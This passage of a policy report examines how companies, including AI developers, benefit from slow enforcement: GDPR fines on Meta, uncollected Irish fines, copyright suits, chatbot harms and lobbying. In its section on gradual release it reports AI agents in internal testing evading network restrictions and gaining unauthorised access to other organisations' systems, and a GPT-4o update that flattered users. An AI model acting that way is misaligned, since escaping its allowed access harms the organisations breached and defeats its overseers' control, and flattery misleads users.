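The European board asked the Irish commission to find out whether it could estimate what Meta had gained from the violation, and to raise the fine if the estimate required it. The commission replied that it couldn't take the gain into account because the board hadn't explained how to estimate it. noyb's *The Irish DPC's Breach of Obligations under the EDPB Decision* (2023), a letter of complaint to the board, objects that the commission never used its power to demand figures from Meta.

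In the letter, noyb then makes an estimate from Meta's published accounts. It was the complainant and wanted a larger fine, but it set out its assumptions.

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Meta's advertising revenue in Europe, July 2018 to September 2022 | €84.7 billion |
| Part from the European Economic Area (EEA: the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein), about 85.5% of users | €72.5 billion |
| Meta's worldwide turnover in 2021 | €109.1 billion |
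| Maximum fine, at 4% of that turnover | €4.36 billion |
| Actual fine | €0.39 billion |
| Difference between the maximum and actual fines | €3.97 billion |

The revenue works out at about €47 million a day. The whole fine was therefore worth about eight days of advertising in the EEA, and the part for the missing legal basis less than two and a half. The maximum fine would have been worth about three months. (The Irish Times gave a higher maximum of €6.12 billion, but it started from a turnover of €153 billion, which is well above the figure in Meta's accounts.)

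The €72.5 billion is Meta's revenue, not its gain from breaking the law. Meta had to pay its costs out of that revenue, and some of it came from advertisements that didn't depend on profiling. noyb's public statement on the case, *Irish Data Protection Authority gives € 3.97 billion present to Meta?*, acknowledges that not all the advertising depended on profiling, but still treats revenue as what should be recovered. It says Meta would have kept up to €68 billion even after a maximum fine.

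The stronger part of noyb's argument is a break-even calculation. If just 6% of the revenue came from unlawful advertising, that amount equalled the maximum fine of €4.36 billion. The threshold is higher if profit is used instead of revenue. Meta's operating profit in 2021 was about 40% of its turnover, so about 15% of the revenue would have to come from unlawful advertising for the profit on it to reach the maximum fine. The profit would exceed the actual fine at a share of only about 1.3%. Meta described personalised advertising as the core of its business, so the share was almost certainly higher than 1.3%. Meta's true gain is the difference between what it earned and what it would have earned by asking for consent, but nobody has worked out the second figure.

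### From contract to consent

Meta met the Irish deadline in April 2023 by switching to legitimate interest. Users could now object, but Meta still didn't ask permission first. In July the EU's Court of Justice, ruling in a German competition case, held that a social network generally can't rely on legitimate interest to personalise advertising without users' consent. Ten days later Norway's regulator used an emergency power to ban the practice for users in Norway, with a penalty of about €90,000 a day if Meta ignored the ban. At the end of October the European board extended it to the whole EEA.

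The emergency ban took less than four months to spread from Norway to the rest of the EEA, whereas the original complaints took four and a half years. Regulators had been able to impose emergency bans since 2018, although the Norwegian authority was in a much stronger position after the Court of Justice ruled.

Meta began asking for consent in November 2023, but anyone who refused had to pay at least €9.99 a month for an ad-free version. The European Data Protection Board said in April 2024 that in most cases large platforms couldn't obtain valid consent by offering only these two options. That November, Meta cut the price and added a free version with less personalised ads. In April 2025 the European Commission fined Meta €200 million for the original offer under the Digital Markets Act, a separate law for the largest platforms. Meta still relies on consent, but after the fine it agreed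 to give users a clearer choice between full and limited personalisation from January 2026.

Meta's European revenue kept rising after it began asking for consent. This suggests that it could have earned much of the €72.5 billion without breaking the law, which would make the gain from the violation much smaller than noyb implies. But in the first year users had to pay to refuse, so that year's revenue is weak evidence of how much Meta would have lost if refusing had been free.

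### How often do regulators issue fines?

noyb's *Data Protection Day* (2025) uses the European board's statistics to calculate that authorities imposed a fine in 1.3% of their cases from 2018 to 2023. The rate was 6.84% in Slovakia and 4.19% in Bulgaria, but only 0.26% in Ireland, 0.10% in France and 0.03% in the Netherlands.

The countries rank quite differently by the total amount of their fines. The law firm DLA Piper's *GDPR fines and data breach survey* (2026) puts all publicly reported fines by January 2026 at €7.1 billion. Ireland imposed €4.04 billion of that, or 57%, including eight of the ten largest fines. France followed with €1.1 billion, although its total may include fines under other privacy laws. Luxembourg was next with €747 million, nearly all of it from a single fine against Amazon. The survey leaves out fines that authorities kept confidential and includes some that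 companies have overturned.

The 1.3% figure doesn't measure how often companies get away with breaking the law, because many complaints are unfounded or concern problems a company can fix in a week. The figure also gives a dispute over one unanswered email the same weight as an investigation into a service with hundreds of millions of users. The Dutch authority, which has the lowest rate, fined Uber €290 million in 2024 for sending drivers' data to the United States. Countries may also count different things. The 16,160 new cases in the Irish Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), for example, include requests for advice.

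noyb contrasts Spain's 378 data-protection fines in 2022 with its 3.7 million speeding tickets. That seems unfair, since a speed camera proves the offence by itself, while a regulator usually has to establish what a company did with somebody's data and whether the law allowed it. The comparison works better for simple violations such as ignoring a person's request for their own data, which regulators could handle in a routine way.

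Ireland's regulator prefers to settle individual complaints where it can, and reported 163 amicable resolutions in cross-border cases in 2025. A settlement may give the complainant what they wanted years before a formal decision would. But the company keeps whatever it gained from its other users, so settling complaints one at a time does little to deter a practice that affects everybody.

Limited funding explains part of the slowness. The Irish commission's budget for 2025 was €29 million, less than the €47 million that noyb estimates Meta earns from advertising each day. The commission had 295 staff at the end of the year, and new cases had risen by 45%. But noyb says that budgets across Europe grew by as much as 130% between 2020 and 2024, and that the Dutch authority's grew by 62% without a significant increase in fines. Both points could be right, since a larger budget helps only if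 an authority uses it for difficult investigations.

### Why Ireland has collected so little

By September 2026 Ireland had imposed about €4.5 billion in fines and collected barely €20 million, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). This is mostly because, under Irish law, a fine becomes payable only when a court confirms it, and a company that appeals within 28 days pays nothing until the appeal is over. In January the Data Protection Commission said it considered none of the fines uncollectable, according to The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission owed more than €4 billion in fines* (2026).

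According to the Data Protection Commission's *Fines* page, last updated in April 2026, hospitals, councils, a credit union and a courier company had paid their fines, often from very small budgets. The large technology companies had appealed against every fine except two, €17 million for Facebook and €450,000 for Twitter. The €17 million is most of what Ireland has ever collected in these fines, and the €390 million imposed on Meta was still under appeal.

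As in the launch calculation, a company can gain from an appeal even if it loses, because the appeal delays payment. Meta's largest GDPR fine was €1.2 billion. At 5% interest, a company that keeps that amount earns €60 million a year, enough to pay a large legal team. If Meta paid its €390 million in fines in May 2028, ten years after the violation began, the payment would be equivalent to about €150 million in 2018 at a 10% discount rate.

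WhatsApp's case shows how slow enforcement can be. Ireland began investigating WhatsApp, which Meta owns, in December 2018 and fined it €225 million in 2021 after the European board demanded a larger fine. WhatsApp challenged the board's decision, but a lower EU court refused to hear the case because the decision was addressed to the Irish regulator. In February 2026 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that WhatsApp could sue and sent the case back, according to the court's press release, *GDPR* (2026). By then, more than seven years after the investigation began, no EU court had examined whether the board was right about WhatsApp's conduct. The Irish regulator says many of its other fines depend on this case.

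Other cases are moving at a similar pace. Ireland's DPC fined Google €403 million in September 2026 over its use of location data between May 2018 and February 2020, according to Duball's *Ireland's DPC fines Google 403M euros to close 2020 location data inquiry*. Google went to court over the fine in November. LinkedIn received a €310 million fine in October 2024. Two years later the parties were still arguing about preliminary issues, and Ireland's Supreme Court had agreed to hear an appeal on them, according to The Irish Times' *Supreme Court to hear appeal on preliminary issues arising in LinkedIn challenge* (2026).

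Companies don't always win by waiting. In June 2026 Ireland's High Court upheld a €530 million fine against TikTok for sending users' data to China, but told the regulator to reconsider its order suspending the transfers (Stanciuc, 2026, *Irish court tells regulator to reconsider TikTok's China data-transfer ban*). A company with TikTok's revenue might well prefer this outcome to having the fine overturned and the order upheld, because it can pay a fine once, whereas an order changes how it operates every day.

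### A company with nothing to seize

Clearview AI, an American company, sells police a search engine for faces. It built its database by copying photographs from websites and social media without permission. The database held about 3 billion images when the New York Times exposed the company in January 2020, and more than 30 billion by 2024.

European regulators acted fairly quickly and agreed about the law. Italy, Greece and France each fined Clearview €20 million in 2022. France added €5.2 million the next year because Clearview had ignored an order to delete French residents' data, and the Netherlands imposed €30.5 million in 2024. The fines total about €96 million, and there is no sign that Clearview has paid any of it.

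Clearview says the GDPR doesn't apply to it because it has no office or customers in the EU. Regulators disagree, since the law also covers foreign companies that monitor people in the EU. But to collect a fine, they need assets they can reach, and American courts generally don't enforce foreign penalties. Clearview also has no European headquarters, so no lead authority handles its case and each country has to pursue it separately.

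Britain fined Clearview £7.5 million in 2022. A tribunal cancelled the fine in 2023 because Clearview's clients were foreign law-enforcement bodies, and a higher tribunal reversed that ruling in October 2025. After three years, the tribunals had decided little more than whether the British regulator had the power to act. Also in October 2025, noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers. Criminal liability might work where fines have failed, because a manager who faces prosecution in Austria can't safely travel to Europe.

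Regulators have done better against Clearview's customers. In 2021 Sweden fined its police for using the software, and the Dutch regulator warned organisations that using it was illegal. This keeps Clearview out of a large market without regulators having to collect fines from it. But Europeans' faces remain in the database, and American police can still search for them.

### Deadlines from 2027

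The EU has adopted a regulation on GDPR procedure to speed up cross-border cases. It entered into force in January 2026 and applies from 2 April 2027. The lead authority will normally have 15 months to produce a draft decision, and can take another 12 in complex cases. Simpler cases have a 12-month limit. The regulation also sets common rules on which complaints authorities must accept, and lets them close a case early once the company has fixed the problem. The lead authority must share its view of the main issues with the other authorities near the start, so that they can disagree before it has spent years on a draft.

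In Meta's advertising case, the Irish draft came about 41 months after the complaint. Under the new limits, it would have been due within 27 months of the lead authority accepting the case, which may happen slightly after the complaint is filed. That would have saved more than a year. The Google location inquiry took more than six and a half years, so the limits could have saved much more time there.

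noyb considers the deadlines too long and the procedure so complicated that it could slow some cases down. A more basic limitation is that the regulation governs authorities and not courts. In Ireland a company will still be able to withhold a fine for as long as its appeals last, and the court delay is already the longest part of several of these cases.

### Can AI developers train on personal data?

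Developers train large language models on huge amounts of text, much of it from the web and full of information about people. They can't ask all these people for consent, so they usually rely on legitimate interest as their legal basis. Whether the law allows this has been in dispute since ChatGPT appeared, and the Italian case against OpenAI ended without settling the question.

Two disputes in 2024 show that regulators can act quickly without issuing a fine. Meta announced that it would train its AI models on the public posts of adult users in Europe. noyb complained in 11 countries, the Irish commission asked Meta to wait, and in June Meta paused the plan before training began. Meta started the training in May 2025, after giving users clearer notice and an easier way to object. X had already been training its Grok model on European posts since May 2024 when the Irish commission took it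 to the High Court in August. X agreed within days to suspend the practice, and later made the commitment permanent for the posts it had collected that summer.

Meta had told people what it was planning, so the regulator could intervene before there was anything to undo. X had already been feeding data to a model for three months, so the regulator could only limit further use of that data. Neither intervention was a fine, so neither would raise the percentage that noyb calculates, but the first delayed Meta by eleven months in a fast-moving market.

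At Ireland's request, the European board issued an opinion on AI models in December 2024. It said that developers can rely on legitimate interest if they have a lawful and specific purpose, the training is necessary for it, and people's rights don't outweigh it. That balance depends partly on what people could reasonably expect, so a post on a public forum differs from a message to a friend. If the training was unlawful, regulators can go as far as ordering the developer to delete the model. In May 2025 a court in Cologne applied similar reasoning to Meta's plan and, in a preliminary ruling, refused a consumer group's request to stop it.

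Formal decisions are taking much longer. Fortune (2024) reported that Ireland opened an inquiry into Google's development of an AI model in September 2024. Ireland opened another into X's training of Grok in April 2025. Neither had led to a fine by April 2026. The board's opinion therefore remains the main guidance, and it leaves each case to the national authorities.

### Would the EU's amendments legalise existing practice?

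In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus package. One clause would state that companies can rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI. National governments were at first against it. A compromise text of 15 April 2026 explicitly opposed the clause, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*, even though the EU's data-protection bodies had said they could accept it with safeguards. *AI systems may rely on 'legitimate interest,' EU simplification package draft says* (Tar and Newman, 2026) reported that similar wording was back in the draft by 21 May. On 21 October the governments adopted it as their negotiating position.

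For ordinary personal data, the clause would mostly write into law what developers already do. *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), from the German site KIberblick, makes this point and notes that developers often rely on legitimate interest today, a legally contested practice. *The Digital Omnibus and AI*, a ztfr.eu blog post written before October, similarly concluded that the Commission's version would clarify the law without transforming it.

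Schrems and noyb see a much larger change. noyb's *AI*, a statement published two days after the vote, calls the clause "digital expropriation" and argues that companies' interests would automatically prevail over people's rights. The clause would cover decades-old posts and people who have never used an AI company's products. The disagreement is about whether developers would still have to weigh their interests against those of the people affected. KIberblick's summary says that the clause refers to the GDPR's existing provision on legitimate interest, which requires that weighing, so a court might well preserve the requirement. If it didn't, the clause would go beyond current practice, under which developers have to pass this balancing test and a regulator can find that they failed.

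The amendments would change more for sensitive data, such as information about health, religion or sexuality. The GDPR prohibits using such data except in narrow circumstances, and legitimate interest isn't one of the exceptions. Anyone who collects text from the whole web will pick up some sensitive data, so on a strict reading large-scale training may be unlawful however careful the developer is. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the governments' position would allow sensitive data in AI training with new safeguards. This would legalize a practice that current law arguably forbids.

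There is a reasonable case for such an exception, since a rule nobody can follow protects people poorly and gives regulators too much discretion over whom to punish. The governments also rejected the narrower definition of personal data that the Commission had wanted, so the rest of the GDPR would still apply to most of the same information.

None of this is law yet. The European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, and its political groups were still far apart in October, according to *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026). Unless the final text provides otherwise, a new legal basis would cover only what companies do after it takes effect, so regulators could still pursue earlier training. But if an inquiry that opened in 2025 took as long as the Google location case, it would end in late 2031. By then, the developer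 would probably have replaced the model several times under the new rules.

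## Are AI developers using the same strategy?

AI developers have often launched products while the law was unclear or nobody was enforcing it. Under the test set out at the start, this is a strategy only if the developer knew of the legal problem, expected a slow response and planned around the delay. Court records often show that a developer knew of the problem, but they seldom show what its executives expected from courts and regulators. Developers' clearest attempts to gain time are in their lobbying.

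### Training on copied books

Anthropic's use of pirated books is the best-documented case. According to the *Order on Fair Use* (2025) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, co-founder Ben Mann downloaded 196,640 books in early 2021 from a collection he knew was pirated. That June he downloaded at least five million copies from LibGen, a pirate library, and in July 2022 Anthropic downloaded at least two million from another. The company could have bought books but preferred to avoid what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called "legal/practice/business slog". Anthropic later became "not so gung ho about" training on pirated books "for legal reasons", but kept them. In 2024 it hired a former Google executive to find another source. He emailed publishers about licences, let the talks lapse, and had his team buy millions of printed books to scan.

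Judge William Alsup ruled that training Claude on the books was fair use, an exception in American copyright law that permits some copying without permission. The authors had not alleged that Claude reproduced their books for users. But Alsup found that fair use did not excuse keeping a permanent library of pirated copies.

Anthropic settled before a trial over damages. In July 2026 Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín approved a payment of $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books (AP, 2026). The law allowed a jury to award between $750 and $150,000 per work, with the highest awards reserved for wilful infringement.

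| Basis | Per book | For 482,000 books |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary legal minimum | $750 | $362 million |
| Settlement | About $3,000 | $1.5 billion |
| Maximum for wilful infringement | $150,000 | $72 billion |

Some authors objected that the settlement was too small. Martínez-Olguín replied that they had not realistically assessed the risks of a trial, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Approves Anthropic's $1.5B Settlement of Copyright Lawsuit* (2026). Others opted out and are still suing.

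If a used book costs $10, Anthropic paid about 300 times the price of a lawful copy. But the $1.5 billion settlement was only about 0.8% of the company's $183 billion valuation in September 2025, the month Alsup first approved the deal. Claude had been on the market since March 2023, about a year before Anthropic started looking for a lawful supply of books. Nobody has established how much later Claude would have launched, or how much worse it would have been, without the pirated books.

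Anthropic knew that the books were pirated. But Amodei's phrase refers to the trouble of acquiring books lawfully, and Alsup's account doesn't describe anyone at the company predicting that the courts would be slow. The evidence shows that the company took a known legal risk to save time and money, but not that it planned to outlast enforcement.

Meta's records come closer to showing a plan. In messages made public through the lawsuit Kadrey v. Meta, employees discussed using LibGen, which they knew was pirated. One document included a warning that press coverage could weaken Meta's position with regulators. An engineering director wrote that if Meta licensed even one book, it could no longer rely on its fair-use strategy. This is evidence that at least one manager wanted to arrange the company's conduct around an unsettled legal question. But his stated aim was to win the fair-use argument,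 and he didn't mention delay.

Meta won on fair use in 2025, but narrowly. According to Contreras (2026), a law professor at the University of Utah, the judge thought that training AI on copyrighted work is usually not fair use, and that Meta won because the other side's lawyers argued poorly. Anthropic says that Judge Alsup's ruling on training "remains the law today", but a trial judge's ruling doesn't bind other courts.

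The first American appeals court to consider AI training ruled against the developer. In September 2026, the Third Circuit upheld Thomson Reuters' win over Ross Intelligence, a startup that had built a legal search tool with material derived from Thomson Reuters' case summaries (Law360, *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*). The judges stressed that the case was not about generative AI, and lawyers expect litigants to test how far the reasoning extends (Law360, *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*).

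Thomson Reuters had sued Ross in 2020, and Ross shut down the following year because it could not afford the litigation. Delay therefore helps only a company that can pay its lawyers and keep selling in the meantime. Bloomberg Law's *Ross Invokes Anthropic National Security Clash in Fair Use Case* (2026) reports that Ross, which kept up its appeal, told the court in March 2026 that the government "heavily relies on AI models" and so fair use was vital to national security. Ross was appealing to the harm of reversing AI deployment, although it no longer had a product to withdraw, and it lost.

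Copyright owners are suing AI developers more often. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Map of Copyright Litigation v. AI companies in United States* (2025) lists 65 lawsuits in December 2025, and the same site's *Map of Copyright Litigation v. AI cos in United States* (2026) lists 138 by late August 2026. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026) reports that, as of November 5, 2026, American courts had still not settled whether developers may train on copyrighted work. Developers have thus been able to sell models trained on it in the nearly four years since ChatGPT's launch, whether or not they planned on a delay.

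### Chatbots and children

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a company whose users talk to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She alleged that one of its chatbots had drawn him into an emotional and sexual relationship. Noam Shazeer, a co-founder, had said in a 2023 interview that he left Google because large companies saw too much "brand risk" in launching anything fun. His remark shows that he knowingly accepted reputational risks that an established company avoided, but he was not talking about legal risks.

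A federal judge let most of Garcia's case proceed in May 2025. That November, Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended conversations, and in January 2026 the company and Google agreed to settle with her and several other families.

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. Their complaint alleges that OpenAI cut months of planned safety testing of its GPT-4o model to one week to launch before a competing Google product. OpenAI denied responsibility, saying that Raine had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Five weeks after the complaint, the company introduced parental controls. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations showing explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. That is 1.2 million of its 800 million weekly users, although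 the figure doesn't show that ChatGPT made any of them worse.

Reuters reported in August 2025 that an internal Meta guidelines document allowed the company's chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", and that Meta's legal and policy staff had approved it. Meta confirmed the document was genuine and said it had removed those passages after Reuters asked about them.

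These records support allegations of carelessness and, in Meta's case, of a deliberate decision to permit something harmful. They contain nothing about how long regulators would take to act. If the Raine family's account of the testing is right, rivalry with Google is enough to explain the haste, even if OpenAI never considered how slowly the law would respond. Lawsuits also changed these AI products much faster than they changed Instagram, partly because companies can't be sure that Section 230 protects text their own models write.

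### Sexual images of real people

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released an image and video generator with a "spicy" setting in August 2025. Within days The Verge reported that it had made topless images of Taylor Swift from a prompt that didn't mention nudity. In late December users of X began getting xAI's chatbot, Grok, to undress women and children in photographs posted on the site. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, extrapolated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

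Governments reacted quickly. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok on the weekend of January 10, 2026, and Britain's regulator opened an investigation on January 12. Within days X said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes. Musk had initially warned that users who made illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it.

xAI had four months' notice that its tools would make such pictures, so its knowledge of the danger is well established. But Musk's warning suggests that he expected the law to hold users responsible, which is different from expecting it to arrive late. No public document shows that xAI planned for slow regulators. If it had, it would have misjudged them badly, because it had to change the product in about three weeks.

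### Missing safety reports

In July 2023 seven American developers promised the White House that they would publish reports on significant new models. The following May, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks and be open about how they applied them.

Several reports then came late or not at all. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published a model card, a short document describing a model's abilities and tests, about three weeks later. Google said the first release had been experimental. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report, on the grounds that it was not a frontier model. xAI missed its own May deadline for a final safety framework. It launched Grok 4 in July and published a model card six weeks later.

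Google's "experimental" label resembles Uber's claim to be a technology company, since the public could use the model. But no law in force required these reports, so the companies were breaking promises rather than exploiting slow enforcement. Such promises could lengthen regulatory lag if legislators relied on them instead of writing rules, but there is no evidence that the companies made them for that reason. Of the four cases, this one is the weakest evidence of a strategy, though it is a good reason not to rely on voluntary promises. California has since required similar reports from the largest developers.

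### Lobbying for time

OpenAI was lobbying over the EU's AI Act before it released ChatGPT. In September 2022 it sent the European Commission a white paper arguing that its GPT-3 model was not in itself a high-risk system, according to documents that Time magazine published the following June. OpenAI therefore knew that the Act might cover models like its own. It took the reasonable position that the strictest duties should apply to companies that put such models to risky uses. It was asking for a narrower rule more than a later one.

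In July 2025, a group of more than 40 European companies, including the French AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the EU AI Act's main duties. They argued that companies couldn't prepare because the guidance and technical standards were behind schedule. The complaint was legitimate, but a pause would still extend the period without those duties.

In the United States, developers have focused on state laws. In March 2025, OpenAI proposed that the federal government exempt developers from state AI rules in return for voluntary cooperation. That spring, the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing many state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Because there were no federal duties to replace the state ones, the ban could have added a decade to the delay in regulation.

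Leading the Future, a campaign group, raised $125 million in 2025 to promote a single national approach to AI regulation. Its main backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The group named Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's AI safety law, as the first candidate it would oppose. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group that supports safety rules.

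Under the federal bills of 2026, developers would take on new duties in exchange for preemption of state laws. In June the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft that would have required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. It would also have barred states for three years from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. A safety group objected that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

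Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the preemption over the next seven weeks and introduced the result in July as the FRONTIER Act. The bill would make the largest developers publish safety frameworks, submit to independent audits and report serious incidents to a new official in the Commerce Department, according to Capitol Releases. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation responded with *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026).

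The House sent the bill to committee on July 23, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) still listed it there in September. That month, Senate negotiators were working on a separate draft. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that the draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies, override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models. Any bill that Congress has not passed by January 3, 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

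Anthropic had been circulating its own bill, which Politico published in October 2026. The Next Web reported that safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Under Anthropic's bill, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by proving to a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws. Anthropic replied that it would rewrite the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough".

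If the government has to win in court before it can block a model, the developer can keep the model on the market while the case continues. This would give developers the same advantage that Irish appeals give companies fined under the GDPR. Delay would instead cost the developer money if an official could block the model first and the developer then had to appeal. There is still a respectable reason to require a court ruling, since an official who can stop a product without proof may do so for political ends.

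Developers have most clearly tried to prolong regulatory lag through lobbying, which has been lawful and often public. They also have a fair argument that following 50 sets of state rules would be expensive. Their requests for preemption are therefore better evidence that they want delay when they propose nothing to replace the state laws.

### Developers that asked for rules

Some developers have asked for rules that would bind them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate committee in May 2023 that the government should license the most capable models. Musk supported California's 2024 safety bill, which OpenAI and Meta opposed and the governor vetoed. Anthropic opposed the proposed ten-year ban on state laws and endorsed the safety law that California passed in 2025.

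In September 2026 Amodei wrote that the industry must slow its improvement of frontier capabilities. Altman and Musk agreed, and the head of Google DeepMind said the direction was right (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026). *Who Can Say No?*, the paper that recounts these statements, accepts them as sincere and argues that a developer can slow its own work but can't make its competitors slow down.

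A company gives up little by asking for rules, and Altman's testimony is in tension with OpenAI's lobbying in Brussels. Holding back a product is better evidence that a company isn't using this strategy, because it can lose its market by waiting. Anthropic had a working version of Claude in the summer of 2022 and, by Amodei's account, chose not to release it for fear of setting off a race. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November and became the best-known company in the industry. Anthropic gave up a commercial advantage by waiting, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to become established before the law arrived. Uber had similarly complained in 2013 that it lost customers by being cautious.

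On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They said in a joint statement that they had told the US government first and were withholding the methods and the names of the algorithms. Their own systems also depend on cryptography, so they had an interest in caution. Still, they gave officials time to act before publicising the problem, which is the opposite of relying on regulators to be slow.

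### Does gradual release help society learn?

Altman set out the main argument for early release in his February 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and Beyond*. If developers release a series of increasingly capable systems, people, institutions and policymakers can see what each one does and adapt while the stakes are still fairly low, instead of having to adjust all at once to very powerful systems that were kept secret. Researchers also can't predict every use of a general-purpose model from inside a laboratory.

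OpenAI tried a cautious form of this in 2019 with GPT-2, a text generator. It published four versions of increasing size between February and November, watched for misuse, and released the largest after finding no strong evidence of any. At each step, OpenAI could use what it had learned to decide whether to publish the next version.

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and the update made it flatter users and endorse bad ideas. Users noticed at once, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. The company later acknowledged that some expert testers had felt something was slightly off before the launch, but that it had gone ahead because users who tried the new version liked it. OpenAI could therefore have learned much about the problem without releasing the update to the public.

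Withdrawing the whole model took longer. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, some users protested that they had lost a companion, and the company restored it for paying customers almost immediately. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, when it said only 0.1% of users were still choosing the model each day. In Ottaviani and Wickelgren's terms, users' emotional attachment raised the reversal cost, even though the software was easy to switch off and a replacement was ready.

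Legislators have also learned to act sooner. California passed a law on companion chatbots in October 2025, a year after Garcia sued and less than three years after ChatGPT appeared. No American legislature had responded to social media nearly as fast. Public release made this possible, because parents and reporters could see what the chatbots were doing. But the argument for gradual release is about increasing capability in small steps, which doesn't require offering each step to hundreds of millions of people at once. A trial limited to adults could have taught OpenAI and Character.AI a good deal about emotional dependence before children used their chatbots.

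Some dangers also appear before release. Between May and July 2026, agents that OpenAI was training and testing internally got around network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of both OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that OpenAI's engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its significance until an audit in July. OpenAI's disclosure of the incident led Anthropic to search about 141,000 of its own test records, and it eventually found four cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Gradual public release would not have helped, because the agents did the damage during internal deployment.

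The argument also depends on lessons from weaker systems applying to stronger ones. A scientific panel set up by the UN General Assembly warned in September 2026 that stopping the OpenAI incident gives no assurance that people can keep control of more capable systems.

### How AI differs from ride-hailing and social media

ChatGPT spread much faster than Facebook, reaching 800 million weekly users in less than three years, so a developer that released a harmful product could become established during a much shorter regulatory lag.

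Only a few companies can afford to build frontier models, which should make them easier to supervise than ride-hailing, where cities had to find thousands of individual drivers. But these companies are making very large spending commitments before regulators decide anything. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information that Anthropic alone made computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Suppliers and investors who depend on that spending would lose money if a government stopped a model, so some of the reversal cost exists before the model has any users.

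AI developers can also point to rivalry between countries, an argument Uber could not have used against a city council. OpenAI told the White House in March 2025 that if Chinese developers could train freely on copyrighted data and American ones could not, the race for AI would effectively be over. Amodei says the perceived need to stay ahead of China limits how far democracies can slow down. These judgements may be sincere, but they also benefit the companies, because any safety duty that delays a release can be portrayed as helping a rival country.

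A company that runs a model on its own computers can change or withdraw it in minutes, as X showed with Grok. But when a developer releases a model with open weights, it publishes the numbers that make up the model, and anyone can download and run a copy that the developer can't recall. In December 2023, Stanford researchers found more than 1,000 images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a collection of links to images that developers had used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5. The startup Runway removed the model from its Hugging Face page in August 2024, nearly two years after publishing it, but people who already had a copy could keep using it.

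Open weights have benefits, including letting outside researchers examine a model and users run it without sharing their data. But once a version's weights are public, the release is practically impossible to reverse, so a regulator that later finds a serious danger can only try to limit how people use the model.

AI may also cause harm on a scale that the earlier industries could not. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, puts the risk that AI kills everybody within a decade above 10%. Nobody can check that estimate against past experience, and many researchers think it far too high. But even a 0.1% risk would mean an average of eight million deaths across a population of eight billion. Uber could pay taxi drivers ten years after it entered their market, but an AI developer couldn't compensate anybody after such a disaster.

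## How do start dates and exemptions in new laws reward early release?

A law can reward early release even if no developer planned around slow regulators. Suppose a safety law starts on 1 January and covers only products released from that day on. Products launched in December get a transitional exemption, so companies have a reason to hurry. If the law instead covered every product in use from 1 January, launching in December would not exempt a product.

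The exemption still affects the company's decisions after launch. Its old product has lower costs than any new competitor's, and a replacement would have to meet the new rules, so updating the old product can be more profitable than building a safer one. For example, the US Clean Air Act of 1970 set strict federal standards for new power plants but largely spared existing ones, which gave electricity companies a reason to keep old coal plants running. If the exemption is permanent, the profitable gap in the earlier launch calculation lasts for the whole life of the product.

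### Chemicals, old drugs and e-cigarettes

The US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let about 62,000 chemicals already in commercial use stay on the market without a safety review. A company with a new chemical had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before making it. To restrict an existing one, the EPA had to show that it posed an unreasonable risk. Over the next 40 years, the EPA restricted only five existing chemicals or groups of chemicals. It tried to ban most uses of asbestos in 1989, but a federal appeals court threw out most of the ban two years later, partly because the EPA had not shown that it had chosen the least burdensome remedy.

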